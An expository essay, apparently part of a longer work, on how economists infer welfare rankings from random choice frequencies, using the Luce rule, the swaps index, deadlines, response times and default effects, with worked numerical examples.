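An indifferent person chooses at random only among options tied for best. An indecisive person may have no preference between two options because she can't compare them, and chooses at random among the options that nothing else clearly beats. Someone who experiments knows what she likes best and chooses it most often, but occasionally tries other options, with worse ones tried less often. The table applies these explanations to Alice, with her original weights, and to the canteen customer who follows the ordinary Luce rule.

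| Why choices vary | When x is better than y | Alice (wine 3, beer 2, soda 1) | Canteen customer (soup 6, salad 3, pie 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | She always chooses x from the pair | Doesn't fit | All equally good |
| Indecision | She always chooses x from the pair | Wine better than soda, other pairs undecided | All equally good |
| Experimentation | She chooses x more often from the pair | Wine, beer, soda | Soup, salad, pie |

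Alice can't be indifferent between wine and beer and between beer and soda, because wine would then be as good as soda, when it is in fact better. Treating her as undecided avoids this contradiction. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat two options as equally good only if they compare in the same way with everything else. Wine and beer don't, because only wine eliminates soda. Under indecision, the strict part of the ranking is the same as a relation that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed for welfare judgements more generally.

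Every two-stage Luce model fits indecision, because a dominance relation is an incomplete preference, but not every one fits experimentation. If soda has weight 9, beer and wine each have weight 1, and wine dominates soda, then soda would have to be at least as good as beer, beer as good as wine, and wine better than soda. No ranking satisfies all three. The conflict can also arise when every dominant option has more weight than the options it dominates. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example with five options, numbered from the highest weight to the lowest, in which 1 dominates 3, 3 dominates 5, and 2 dominates 4. The person chooses 3 more often than 4 when only those two are available, but once 1 is added she never chooses 3 and sometimes chooses 4, so 3 and 4 must tie. Similarly, 4 and 5 must tie. That would make 3 and 5 tie as well, but because 3 dominates 5, it must be better.

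When a model fits more than one explanation, the welfare conclusion can depend on which one the analyst assumes. The canteen customer's choices fit both experimentation and indifference. Her weights give her preference ranking if she is experimenting but are irrelevant to her welfare if she is indifferent. Neither explanation covers mistakes or random attention, which Ok and Tserenjigmid deliberately set aside. The choices of the person with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c and weights of 2, 5 and 1 also fit both explanations. An analyst who assumed indifference would call the three options equally good, and one who assumed experimentation would rank b first, although a is best for that person.

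## When a preference ranking can be read off choice frequencies

Economists have proposed several ways to rank options for a person whose choices conflict, without first determining why. A cautious method leaves two options unranked if the person has ever chosen each over the other, while a bolder method ranks the one chosen more often higher. The person with true utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, and choice weights of 2, 5 and 1, is a good test of both methods because we know her true ranking is a, b, c.

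### Ranking options only when choices never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel set out the cautious approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Their unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. It therefore never ranks an option she chose below another that was available, and under weak assumptions it contains no cycles.

Given enough data, someone who follows the Luce rule will have chosen every option from every menu that contains it, so this relation ranks no option above another. For the person in the example, this result is useless but not wrong, because the analyst never concludes that b is better than a.

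With little data, the analyst may well conclude that she prefers b to a, when in fact she prefers a. Suppose she faces each of the four menus of two or more options once. He ranks b above a if she takes b from {a, b} (probability 5/7) and doesn't take a from the full menu (probability 3/4), so he gets the order wrong about 54% of the time. He gets it right only 11% of the time, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Across all three pairs, he can rank 76% on average after one round of menus, but fewer than 2% after ten rounds.

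Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how much the relation can rank in real data. In a laboratory experiment, 102 students chose among plans that paid out 48 euros in instalments over nine months. The plans came in two sets of four, and each student chose once from each of the 11 possible menus in each set. The choices of 53% of the students contained a cycle. Even for these students, the relation on average ranked 80% of the pairs and left 1.32 candidates for the best plan in each menu. The paper also studied the groceries that 1,193 people living alone bought over ten years. All of them made inconsistent choices, yet the relation ranked 99.2% of the pairs of baskets they had bought and left 1.31 candidates per menu.

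These results are better than some theorists had expected. A student who picked every plan at random would have had only about a third of the pairs ranked, so the students were clearly choosing more consistently than that. But each student saw each menu once, and shoppers seldom buy the same basket twice, so nobody had many chances to reverse a choice. The grocery data also didn't cover every possible menu, and the relation contained cycles for 19% of the shoppers. A stricter relation, which ranks x above y only if their comparisons with all other options agree, had no cycles and still ranked 98.5% of the pairs. Bouacida and Martin measured how much guidance such relations give, not whether people would be better off following it.

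### Counting the options that a person passed over

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), Apesteguia and Ballester use choice frequencies to infer a person's preference ranking. They start from a candidate ranking and, for each of her choices, count the options on the menu that the ranking places above the one she took. These are the options that would have to swap places with her choice to make it the best available. They average the counts over all her choices. The swaps index is the lowest average that any ranking achieves, and the swaps preference is the ranking that achieves it.

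Counting this way gives some mistakes more weight than others. The true ranking scores one if she takes her second-best option from a menu of ten, and nine if she takes the worst. An older method, by Houtman and Maks, treats both mistakes alike, because it looks for the ranking that fits the most choices and discards the choices that don't fit.

The two methods can produce different rankings. Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z. From {y, z}, she takes y 45% of the time and z 55%. From all three, she takes x 60% of the time, y 30% and z 10%. If the two menus are equally common, the swaps preference is x, y, z, but the older method puts z above y. It counts choosing y and choosing z as equally wrong when x is available, so her taking y three times as often as z from the full menu doesn't affect how it ranks them.

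For each choice, the swaps score counts the available options ranked above the one she took. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of options. In each pair, the best ranking puts first the option she chose more often from menus containing both, unless these majorities form a cycle. Menus that contain only one of the two don't affect the comparison, so a canteen that serves salad more often than soup can't push salad up the ranking this way, although it can when the analyst just counts meals.

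Apesteguia and Ballester's index and the unambiguous choice relation can rank the same two options in opposite orders. In one of their examples, nearly all the data come from two menus. The person takes x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. In the other 2 of 100 choices, she takes y from {x, y, z} and z from {x, z}, once each. She never takes x when z is available, so the unambiguous choice relation puts z above x. The swaps preference is x, y, z, because any ranking with z above x contradicts her choices from at least one of the two common menus. Which ranking is better depends on how much an analyst trusts the indirect evidence for x over z, through y, compared with the two direct observations.

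### The wrong ranking wins

If the person with weights of 2, 5 and 1 faces the four menus equally often, the ranking b, a, c has an average score of about 0.321. It scores 2/7 for {a, b}, 1/3 for {a, c}, 1/6 for {b, c} and 0.25 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.5 for the full menu. The true ranking has the same scores for {a, c} and {b, c}, but it scores 5/7 for {a, b} and 0.875 for the full menu, so its average is about 0.522.

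| Candidate ranking | Options passed over per choice |
|---|---|
| b, a, c | 0.321 |
| b, c, a | 0.436 |
| a, b, c (true) | 0.522 |
| c, b, a | 0.728 |
| a, c, b | 0.814 |
| c, a, b | 0.929 |

The true ranking comes third. Changing how often she faces each menu wouldn't put it first, because the odds of b over a are 5 to 2 in every menu that contains both. For anyone who follows the Luce rule, the swaps preference ranks options by their choice weights.

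Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that the ranking is more trustworthy when the index is low. Here the index can't show that the ranking is wrong, because it measures how inconsistent her choices are. If a had a weight of 5 and b a weight of 2, the swaps preference would be correct and the index would still be 0.321. If heavier advertising raised b's weight from 5 to 50, the index would fall to about 0.117, because a strong bias makes choices more consistent, and the wrong ranking would look more trustworthy.

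The same is true of the measure in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023). Ok and Tserenjigmid pick a percentage and keep, from each menu, the options whose probability is at least that percentage of the highest one. They then ask whether someone maximising a preference, possibly an incomplete one, could have chosen exactly those options. A person who follows the Luce rule passes at every percentage, so they classify her as maximally rational, whether or not her weights reflect her welfare. They also object that the swaps index, in its basic form, doesn't allow ties, so it rates someone who picks evenly among options she likes equally as the least rational chooser.

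### When the index finds the true preference

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the true preference is a swaps preference if choices satisfy a condition called preference monotonicity. Under this condition, if x is better than y, the person chooses x at least as often as y in total across the menus she faces that contain both, and strictly more often if one of those menus is {x, y} itself. If the data also include every menu, the true preference is the only swaps preference.

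The proof turns any wrong ranking into the true one by swapping neighbours. A wrong ranking always has some option y directly above a better option x. Swapping them leaves every other pair in the same order, so the score changes only for choices of x or y from menus that contain both. Each choice of x then adds one less to the score, and each choice of y adds one more. She chooses x at least as often as y, so the swap can't raise the score. Repeated swaps lead to the true ranking without ever raising the score, so no other ranking can have a lower score than the true one.

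In the a, b, c example, exchanging b and a in the ranking b, a, c raises the score by 0.201 because she chooses b more often. Reading a preference ranking off choice frequencies therefore depends on whether people satisfy the condition, and Apesteguia and Ballester show that several standard models do.

One model in which choice frequencies reveal the preference ranking is the random-utility model with independent disturbances that all follow the same distribution. If x is better than y, any set of disturbances that leads to y being chosen would lead to x being chosen if the disturbances of x and y were swapped. The original and swapped disturbances are equally likely, so x is chosen at least as often as y. The distribution can differ between menus, as long as it is the same for every option within a menu.

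A person may also know what she wants but sometimes choose something else by mistake. In one model, she takes the best of three options 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, so the choice frequencies from best to worst are 70%, 15% and 15%. In another, if she misses the best option she moves on to the second-best, which she also misses 30% of the time, so the frequencies are 70%, 21% and 9%.

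In a third kind of model, controlling her choices takes a person effort, and choosing an option with a given probability takes the same effort for every option. She never chooses a worse option more often than a better one, because swapping the two probabilities would take the same effort and give her a better result on average.

In all these models, mistakes are not biased towards any option. Each argument fails if there is an initial bias. If y's disturbance has a higher average than x's, the two sets of disturbances are no longer equally likely. If a salient option has a lower cost of being chosen, as in Chambers and colleagues' model, exchanging the probabilities changes the cost.

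For someone who follows the Luce rule, preference monotonicity is equivalent to alignment. The odds of choosing x over y are w(x) to w(y) in every menu that contains both, so she chooses the better option more often exactly when it has more weight. An analyst who uses monotonicity to defend the weight order as the preference order is therefore assuming his conclusion. For other people, monotonicity is a weaker condition because it only has to hold on average over menus.

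That averaging has its own drawback, because the ranking can depend on how often each set of options is available. In the earlier example of the random consideration model, a is better than c and c is better than b, and the person considers a, c and b with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Over 100 visits to a shop that stocks only a and b, and 100 to one that stocks all three, she takes a about 60 times and b about 76 times. If she instead makes 50 visits to the smaller shop and 150 to the larger one, she takes a about 60 times and b only about 50 times. Her tastes and attention are the same, but the swaps index ranks b above a in the first case and a above b in the second, because c was in stock on more of her visits. In both cases it wrongly ranks c above a.

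Apesteguia and Ballester name consideration-set models as the main case that their condition excludes. The index follows from seven properties, including neutrality, which requires the index to stay the same when the options are renamed. Neutrality prevents an analyst from treating a heavily advertised product differently from an obscure one, so Apesteguia and Ballester also offer a version without it. To use that version, an analyst has to know which options need different treatment, and can't learn this from a person's Luce choices.

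### Mistakes that lean in one direction

Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, extend the method to shoppers who divide a budget between goods. There are too many possible bundles to count, so they measure the volume of affordable bundles better than the chosen one. Their monotonicity condition has to hold in each choice situation separately. It holds if a shopper's mistakes are spread evenly over everything she can afford or follow a continuous version of the logit form.

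Choosing the ranking with the lowest score fails for a shopper who makes more sensible mistakes. Suppose she knows she should spend her whole budget but isn't sure how to divide it, so her mistakes are all bundles that cost exactly what she has. The ranking with the lowest score then makes her indifferent between all of these bundles, because under that ranking none of them counts as a mistake. If she always spends exactly her budget, Lu and Netzer can fix this by treating the problem as a choice of how much of one good to buy.

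The repair doesn't work in their insurance example. A buyer's risk aversion varies evenly around its true level from one occasion to the next, but the amount of cover she buys doesn't rise in proportion to it, so her purchases bunch towards high cover. The index therefore ranks more cover above less. Among utility functions of the right form, it selects only those with risk aversion at or above the top of her range. An adviser who relied on the index would sell her too much insurance.

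Monotonicity also fails in Matějka and McKay's model of costly information, even when choices are pooled over all occasions. In Lu and Netzer's example, x is worth 2 and y is worth 0 on 35% of days, while x is worth 0 and y is worth 1 on the other days. The average value is 0.70 for x and 0.65 for y, but with λ = 1 the person chooses x on only about 45% of days. Pooled choices correctly ranked the commuter's bridge above her tunnel, but here they give the wrong order even with only two options.

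A simpler failure can occur when a person usually accepts the default and the default is always the same bundle. If that bundle isn't her best one, the index will rank it too high. Lu and Netzer show that such influences do less harm when they vary. It is enough that she chooses better bundles more often on average over the ways of presenting the same menu, as long as any single bundle that she chooses with positive probability is best for her.

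The same averaging can work with a short menu. Suppose a has a weight of 2 and b a weight of 1, and the best spot on the shelf multiplies a product's weight by four. The person chooses a 33% of the time when b has the spot and 89% of the time when a has it. If the shop alternates the two products in that spot, she chooses a 61% of the time overall, and the swaps index ranks a first. If b always has the spot, she chooses a only 33% of the time. Rotation can remove a bias caused by shelf position, but not a bias towards b's brand name, because b carries that name in every position.

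### Building alignment into the definition of preference

In Ke's consistent-mistakes model, better options have more weight by definition, because Ke, like Gul and colleagues, defines a person's preference by her choice frequencies. Several axioms then imply that she follows the Luce rule with weights

w(p) = φ(U(p)),

where U(p) is the expected utility of p and φ is a strictly increasing function that turns utility into a tendency to choose. Since φ is increasing, the weights can't be misaligned with U. For the person with weights of 2, 5 and 1, this definition makes b the truly preferred option, and her choices of a count as mistakes.

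The options in the model are lotteries, which fix the scale of utility, as in ordinary expected utility theory, while choices between sure things would fix only the order of the options. Knowing the scale lets an analyst see how error rates depend on what is at stake. In Ke's example, a person chooses an option worth 1 over one worth 0 with probability 90%, but an option worth 101 over one worth 100 with probability only 60%. The logit form would require the same probability in both cases, because the gap in utility is the same.

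Lotteries also make the model easier to refute. One axiom requires that if she prefers b to a, she also prefers an even chance of b or c to an even chance of a or c. Suppose b's advantage comes from a bright package that she sees only when b is on offer. When the lotteries are described on paper, the package doesn't bias her. With λ at 1, she would then choose the lottery containing a about 62% of the time, since it is worth 2 on average and the other is worth 1.5. At the counter she still chooses b over a, which violates the axiom, so the analyst learns that something is wrong. But if she is drawn to b's name wherever it appears, including in the description of a lottery, she can satisfy the axiom perfectly. The analyst can then use the lotteries to measure the strength of the attraction more precisely, but not to learn whether b is good for her.

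Choices between menus provide another test. Ke assumes that people foresee their own mistakes, so choosing a menu is like choosing the lottery over outcomes that it leads to. A canteen that serves only a leads to a for certain. The diner should therefore choose between an a-only canteen and a b-only canteen at the same odds, 2 to 5, as between a and b on one counter. If she books the a-only canteen the day before more often than that, the axiom fails, most likely because something at the counter pulls her towards b. As with lotteries, the test cannot detect this pull if she feels it equally when she books.

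### Comparing inferred rankings with reported ones

Testing whether people satisfy preference monotonicity requires a measure of preference that doesn't come from the same choices. Caliari (2023) provides a test of this kind in *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference*. Caliari argues that existing methods either depend on a particular model of behaviour or, like the unambiguous choice relation, rank fewer and fewer pairs as the data grow. As a remedy, Caliari proposes a property called Informational Responsiveness, which concerns how a method uses the information in the data. As the data set grows, the methods with this property are the ones that recover the utility function behind a broad class of models, which Caliari calls preference monotonic.

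In the experiment, participants answered a sequence of questions about outcomes involving time and risk, then reported their preferences over some of the alternatives. The rankings inferred by methods with Informational Responsiveness matched the reported ones significantly better than those inferred by other methods.

This is a reason to use frequencies instead of refusing to rank whenever choices conflict, but it is weaker evidence that frequencies show what is good for people. A method that ranks more pairs has more chances to match a full report, so part of the advantage may come from completeness alone. A bias can also affect both measures. Someone who is drawn to early payments when she chooses may be just as drawn to them a few minutes later when she reports her preferences. If she thinks again when asked to report, the comparison could expose misaligned weights, but only for pairs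 where her choices and her report differ.

### Lines of known length

Duffy and Smith (2025), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, avoid this difficulty by setting the options' values themselves. Participants chose one line from a set of two to six and earned more money the longer it was. They had to click to view the lines, and the experiment varied how close the lengths were. Anyone who wants more money ranks the lines from longest to shortest, so the researchers know the preference ranking exactly.

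Over 10,989 choices, participants took the longest line 96% of the time in the easy task, 75% in the medium one and 38.5% in the difficult one. Accuracy also fell as sets grew, from 78% with two lines to 63% with six. But low accuracy doesn't imply misaligned weights. Even in the difficult task, participants took the longest line more often than the second longest at every menu size. They also took the second longest more often than the third longest in all 12 combinations of difficulty and menu size with at least three lines. On average, choice frequencies ranked the three longest lines correctly.

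The Luce rule also did well. As a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the table shows how often participants chose the longest line when they chose one of the two longest, calculated from Duffy and Smith's counts.

| Task | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | 5 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Medium | 83% | 82% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Difficult | 53% | 54% | 55% | 55% | 54% |

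The shares change little along each row, and Duffy and Smith found no significant effect of the number of lines once they allowed for difficulty and length. The difficult cells contain between 229 and 765 choices, so a change of a few points could go undetected. They also tested another consequence of the Luce rule, that the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c should equal the odds of a over c. Data from a related experiment, in which 117 people compared lines two at a time, didn't reject it. Both results pool choices from many people, so they don't show that each participant had constant odds.

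Duffy and Smith then compared the double exponential disturbances behind the logit form with normal ones. The logit form fitted better in every comparison in their appendix, whichever way they translated length into utility. The differences were small with two, three or six lines. Some were enormous with four or five lines, but there the normal model sometimes did about as badly as random guessing, which suggests that the estimation failed rather than that the disturbances were so far from normal.

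The experiment is good evidence that when people want one simple thing and only have trouble seeing which option has the most of it, their weights are aligned and the Luce rule describes them well. But lines have no brands, and people don't habitually choose a particular line. The closest thing to an initial bias came from the letters labelling the lines. With six lines, participants found the longest one 73% of the time when it was labelled D but 55% of the time when it was labelled A.

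The better label more than doubled the odds of choosing the longest line (2.7 to 1, against 1.2 to 1). In the difficult task, the longest line beat the second longest by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. If the second-longest line had always been labelled D and the longest always A, participants might well have chosen the shorter of the two more often. The researchers got the right order partly because the longest line appeared under each letter about equally often, whereas products in a shop are not balanced across labels in this way.

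## Using time limits, response times and changed conditions to separate bias from preference

The researchers in the line experiment knew which line was best because they had measured the lines. An analyst can't measure soup and salad to find out which one a person prefers, but changing the conditions under which she chooses, or recording how long she takes, can provide evidence that a single set of Luce weights doesn't contain.

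### Comparing two deadlines

In the deadline model, the logarithm of a person's odds of choosing a over b when she has t seconds to decide is

log odds at t = (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b).

The bias gap, α(a) − α(b), is the same at every deadline, and it is all that remains when she has no time to think. Subtracting it gives

change in log odds = (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t).

Since λ is positive, the change has the same sign as the utility gap. So the option whose odds rise when she has time to think is the better one, even if she still chooses it less often.

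The next table shows this for the person whose utilities for a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1, and whose initial biases are about −2.31, −0.39 and −1.

| Noise parameter | Odds of a over b | Odds of a over c | Odds of b over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no time) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

When λ is 1, her odds of choosing a over b have risen from 0.15 to 0.40, so a must be better. She still chooses b two and a half times as often as a, which is why every method based on choice frequencies ranked b first. The odds in the other two columns also rise, and the three increases together give the true ranking of a, b, c. With 100 choices between a and b at each of the first two deadlines, the analyst would see the odds of choosing a over b increase more than 99% of the time.

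Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that choices at several deadlines, including zero, determine the utilities, not just the ranking, up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The choices also determine the biases up to a common constant and, once the analyst has chosen the unit of utility, the noise at each deadline. Suppose the analyst sets the utility of c at 0 and that of a at 1. With λ at 1, thinking raises the log odds of a over c by 2 and those of b over c by 1, so b gets a utility of 1/2, which matches its true position halfway between the other two.

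Nobody can choose in zero seconds, so the analyst has to compare a short deadline with a longer one. The bias still cancels, but he now needs to know which deadline has less noise. If extra time makes this person bored or distracted, so that λ rises from 0.5 to 1, her odds of choosing a over b fall from 1.09 to 0.40. All the other odds move the wrong way too, and an analyst who assumed that noise had fallen would infer the exact reverse of her ranking. He can guard against this by including a choice with a known answer, such as five euros or four. If her odds of taking five fall at the longer deadline, he knows that noise has risen and can reverse the ranking he inferred.

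The snack-choice experiment from which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues took their thresholds suggests that ordinary time limits change noise enough for this method to work. The same utilities explained choices under high and low time pressure, but the threshold for deciding was higher when people had more time. In the deadline model, a rise of that size would multiply the odds of choosing the better snack by about 1.8 for each unit of difference in utility between the two snacks.

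### When the bias changes too

The method goes wrong if the initial bias fades as she thinks. Suppose b is better than a by 0.2, and an advertisement initially gives b odds of 4 to 1. Five seconds later λ is 1, but her memory of the advertisement has faded, so the remaining bias alone would give b odds of only 2 to 1. Her odds of choosing b are then about 2.4 to 1. Because the odds have fallen from 4 to 1, the analyst wrongly concludes that a is better.

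A longer deadline can expose this mistake. If λ eventually falls to 0.1 and the bias disappears, her odds of choosing b rise to about 7.4 to 1, well above where they began. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model rules out such a reversal, because once an option's odds exceed their initial level at one deadline, they must exceed it at every longer deadline.

Their model also requires that if thinking shifts the log odds of a over b by more than those of c over d at one deadline, it does so at every other deadline. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, when choices satisfy Luce's axioms and vary continuously with the options at every deadline, this condition holds exactly when the choices fit the biased formula. An analyst with three or more options and several deadlines can therefore check whether a constant bias is plausible before relying on it.

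No such check can detect an influence that grows with thought in the same way as utility. Suppose c's label makes a false health claim in small print, which adds 3 to how good c seems to anyone who reads it. A shopper misses the claim when she is hurried, but reads and believes it when she has more time. Her odds of choosing c over a then rise with time, her choices satisfy every condition of the model, and the analyst ranks c first even though it is the worst option. Deadlines show which options a person comes to favour as she considers the information she has, and those options are better for her only if that information is correct.

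### What response times add

An analyst who can't impose deadlines may still be able to record how long each choice takes. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use response times to solve a different problem with inferring preferences from choice frequencies. Their model has no initial bias. Each option's utility varies around its true average from one choice to the next, and because this variation can be lopsided, the option chosen more often may have the lower average.

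Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. The person values an amount of money m at m^r, where r depends on her mood and is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 1.4. She takes the lottery when r is above 1, which is 40% of the time. Yet the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher than the sure payment's, because she strongly prefers the lottery when she is in the mood for risk and only moderately prefers the sure payment when she isn't.

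(The example depends on averaging m^r. One could also ask what sure payment the lottery is worth to her in each mood and average those amounts. The result is about 0.88, which is less than 1, so the sure payment would be better. When tastes vary, even an analyst who knows them all has to decide how to add them up.)

Choice frequencies show only how often each option is ahead, but response times also carry information about how far ahead it is, because people decide faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks ranging from comparing numbers to picking a favourite colour. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that it also holds outside the laboratory. Journal editors, for example, take longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close.

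Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time depends only on the size of the lead, and not on which option is leading. They prove that x is then at least as good as y on average if the following holds for every time t:

number of times she chose x within t seconds ≥ number of times she chose y within t seconds.

Suppose someone chooses between x and y 100 times, taking x 60 times and y 40 times. Within one second she has taken x 20 times and y 8 times, and within two seconds x 45 times and y 25 times. If x is also ahead at every other cutoff, x is better. If she has instead taken y 15 times and x 10 times within the first second, the condition fails and the analyst can't rank the two.

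The proof is short. Choices of x within t seconds are the occasions on which x led by at least a certain amount, and choices of y within t seconds are those on which y led by at least the same amount. So the condition means that, for any amount g, x leads by more than g at least as often as y does. The average lead of x over y is

(sum over all g of the chance that x leads by more than g) − (sum over all g of the chance that y leads by more than g),

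where the sums are integrals, and this can't be negative. The analyst doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to a given lead.

In the lottery example, the condition correctly leaves the two options unranked. She chooses the sure payment 60% of the time overall, but her strongest feelings all favour the lottery, so the fastest 20% or so of her choices all go to it. An analyst who looked only at the overall percentage would have ranked the sure payment first and noticed nothing unusual.

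Given enough observations, the condition always finds the right order if the data come from a logit model or from a drift diffusion model in which neither option has a head start. Benkert and colleagues applied it to an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people chose between snacks, and report that it ranked the options in slightly more than 60% of the cases where people's choices varied. It may have failed to rank the others because the variation was lopsided, the samples were small, or some options were quicker to choose.

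### Predicting choices that nobody has seen

Response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared directly. Suppose she usually chooses both a and b over a reference snack, z. The analyst can find the time by which she has chosen a over z on half of all occasions, and do the same for b. If her utilities vary symmetrically around their averages, she prefers the snack with the shorter time, because its utility typically exceeds z's by more.

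Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this on real choices, using Clithero's data on choices between z and each of 17 snacks to predict choices between the snacks. Their predictions were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for an ordinary logit model. Many of those predictions don't need response times, since a snack usually chosen over z should be chosen over one usually rejected in favor of z. For the pairs where only response times could help, Benkert and colleagues found that about 65% of predictions were right, modestly better than guessing. Accuracy approached 100% for the pairs with the largest differences in response time.

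If habit or packaging favours the same snack in both sets of choices, the method can correctly predict what people go on to choose and still rank the snacks wrongly for welfare.

### Fast choices and head starts

For the person with weights of 2, 5 and 1, the logit form with λ at 1 creates a difficulty. If the analyst counts the bias as part of b's lead over a, that lead varies symmetrically around log 2.5, or about 0.92. Choices of b then outnumber choices of a at every cutoff, so the response-time condition ranks b above a. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to her, because it requires disturbances that average zero, and hers favour b.

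Timing can still help if the bias is a head start in the drift diffusion model. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that this model reduces to the logit form when the analyst ignores response times. Suppose a is better by 1 and the threshold is 1, but the running total begins halfway to the threshold for b. The person then chooses b about 54% of the time. Many of these choices are fast because the total starts closer to b's threshold, so b is ahead at every time cutoff. But the response-time condition again gives the wrong order.

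She chooses a on about 73% of the slowest occasions. In this model, the influence of the starting point fades when neither option wins quickly, and the odds approach those of a person with no head start, which here are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a. An analyst who compared her fast and slow choices would see b's advantage disappear, much as it does with longer deadlines.

This comparison depends more on the model than the deadline method does. The chooser decides when to stop, so her slow choices come from occasions when the evidence happened to be unclear. In a different model, slow choices might be unusual for other reasons. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses can affect response times independently of utility.

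### When a high price stops people from looking

Prices can separate attention from preference if the analyst knows how they affect each. In Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, shoppers choose between buying a product and keeping their money. Each ignores the product if its price is above a personal limit, and these limits differ. Otherwise all the shoppers have the same preferences and the same income. The share who buy at price p is therefore

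share of shoppers whose limit is above p, if the product is worth more than p to them, and 0 otherwise.

As the price rises, some shoppers stop considering a product that would still be worth buying, so their choices alone make it look as if they don't want it. If other shoppers pay attention at any price, they will keep buying until the price reaches what the product is worth. The lowest price at which nobody buys is therefore the product's value to everyone, including those who had stopped considering it.

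In Patel's example, the share of shoppers who buy falls steadily from two thirds at $1 to one third at $2 and zero at $3. The table gives two answers for what shoppers lose when the price rises from $1 to $2.

| Shoppers | Loss if all are attentive and their tastes differ | Loss if tastes are the same and attention differs |
|---|---|---|
| Third who never buy | $0 | $0 |
| Third who stop buying | Between $0 and $1 | At least $2 |
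| Third who keep buying | $1 | $1 |

If tastes differ, the shoppers who stop buying valued the product at between $1 and $2, so they lose 50 cents each on average. If only attention differs, they were paying $1 for a product worth at least $3 to them. The average loss over all shoppers is then at least $1, twice the 50 cents under the first explanation. This is only a lower bound because sales fall smoothly to zero, so the last shoppers to leave may also have stopped looking. The analyst can get an exact figure only if some shoppers are attentive at every price, and those shoppers would all leave at the same price.

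Patel proves that this ambiguity is general. If attentive shoppers with different tastes could have produced the data, and income doesn't affect their choices, then inattentive shoppers who all have the same tastes could have produced them too. Price variation reveals the product's value only because the model assumes that everyone values it equally. A survey experiment that Patel cites gives some independent support for the model's account of attention. A high price affected which smartphones half of the students considered, and price was the only one of 16 features that they used to rule phones out.

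The method also requires a price at which nobody buys. No such price exists under the Luce rule, so any cutoff an analyst chose would depend on the sample size.

Other studies separate attention from utility by finding something that changes only one of them, such as a feature that affects whether people consider a product but not how much they like it. They may also use surveys of which brands people know. Patel doesn't need either method, because the model allows price to affect both attention and utility, but it has to assume identical tastes.

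### Choices under better conditions

A more direct approach is to use choices made without the bias as the standard. Suppose the customer chose b over a at odds of 5 to 2, but chooses a over b at odds of 2.7 to 1 when the canteen serves both under plain labels. If the plain labels remove the bias without changing λ, then a is better, and the shift in log odds of about 1.9 measures how strongly the old labels biased the choice.

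Patel describes an influential study of this kind, by Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009). Shoppers usually saw sales tax only at the register, but in one condition the researchers displayed prices that included it. Demand fell significantly, although the total price was the same. The researchers assumed that the choices shoppers made when they saw the full price served them best. They could then measure the mistakes people made when they overlooked the tax.

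An experiment on COVID-19 vaccination shows how well an analyst can infer preferences from biased conditions alone. Serra-Garcia and Szech asked about 600 people whether they intended to get vaccinated. One group read that they already had an appointment, and accepting the vaccine was the preselected answer. For a second group, the preselected answer was to have no appointment. A third group had to choose without a preselected answer. The shares who declined the vaccine were 30.3%, 34.2% and 33.5%, respectively.

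Benkert and colleagues took the third group as the benchmark and tried to predict its answer from the other two. They compared three methods:

- Averaging the two biased groups gives 32.3%.
- A method by Goldin and Reck uses only people who choose against the preselected answer, since the default can't explain their choices. These were 30.3% of the first group and 65.8% of the second, so the estimate is 30.3/(30.3 + 65.8), or 31.5%.
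- Benkert and colleagues' own method uses response times and gives 33.8%.

The method assumes that a truly indifferent person takes equally long to accept either default, and that people who like the default accept it faster. The analyst looks for a time at which the share who have accepted "no vaccine" in the group with that default and the share who have accepted "vaccine" in the other group add up to 100%. By then, everyone in the first group who truly prefers no vaccine has accepted it, so the first group's share estimates how many people prefer no vaccine.

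The response-time estimate is very close to the benchmark, but the experiment is too small to settle which method is best. With about 200 people in a group, each share has a standard error of more than three percentage points, which is larger than the differences between the three estimates and the benchmark. When Benkert and colleagues drew new samples from the two biased groups, their method came closest 55% of the time. They held the benchmark fixed at 33.5%, so this figure does not reflect uncertainty in the benchmark. Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) have since applied response times to large representative surveys, where their method also measures how biased the answers are.

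### Informed people as the standard

An analyst can look for people who choose well under ordinary conditions instead of looking for better conditions. For example, the analyst might use what pharmacists buy for their own headaches to judge whether other shoppers gain anything from an expensive brand. Patel's attentive shoppers and the people who choose against the default in Goldin and Reck's method serve the same purpose.

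All these comparisons assume that informed and uninformed people want the same things. Pharmacists may care less about packaging because they know it makes no difference, or because packaging interests them less. Their choices are a guide for others only if the first reason is correct. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people who are alike in other observable ways, which helps if the relevant differences in taste follow age, income or other traits the analyst has recorded.

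Patel finds it philosophically unappealing to judge a person's welfare by other people's choices, and recommends checking the results with experiments where possible. Showing the same person the same options under different conditions avoids this problem. Choices from different groups, as in the vaccination study, can show how many people prefer each option but not which people were mistaken.

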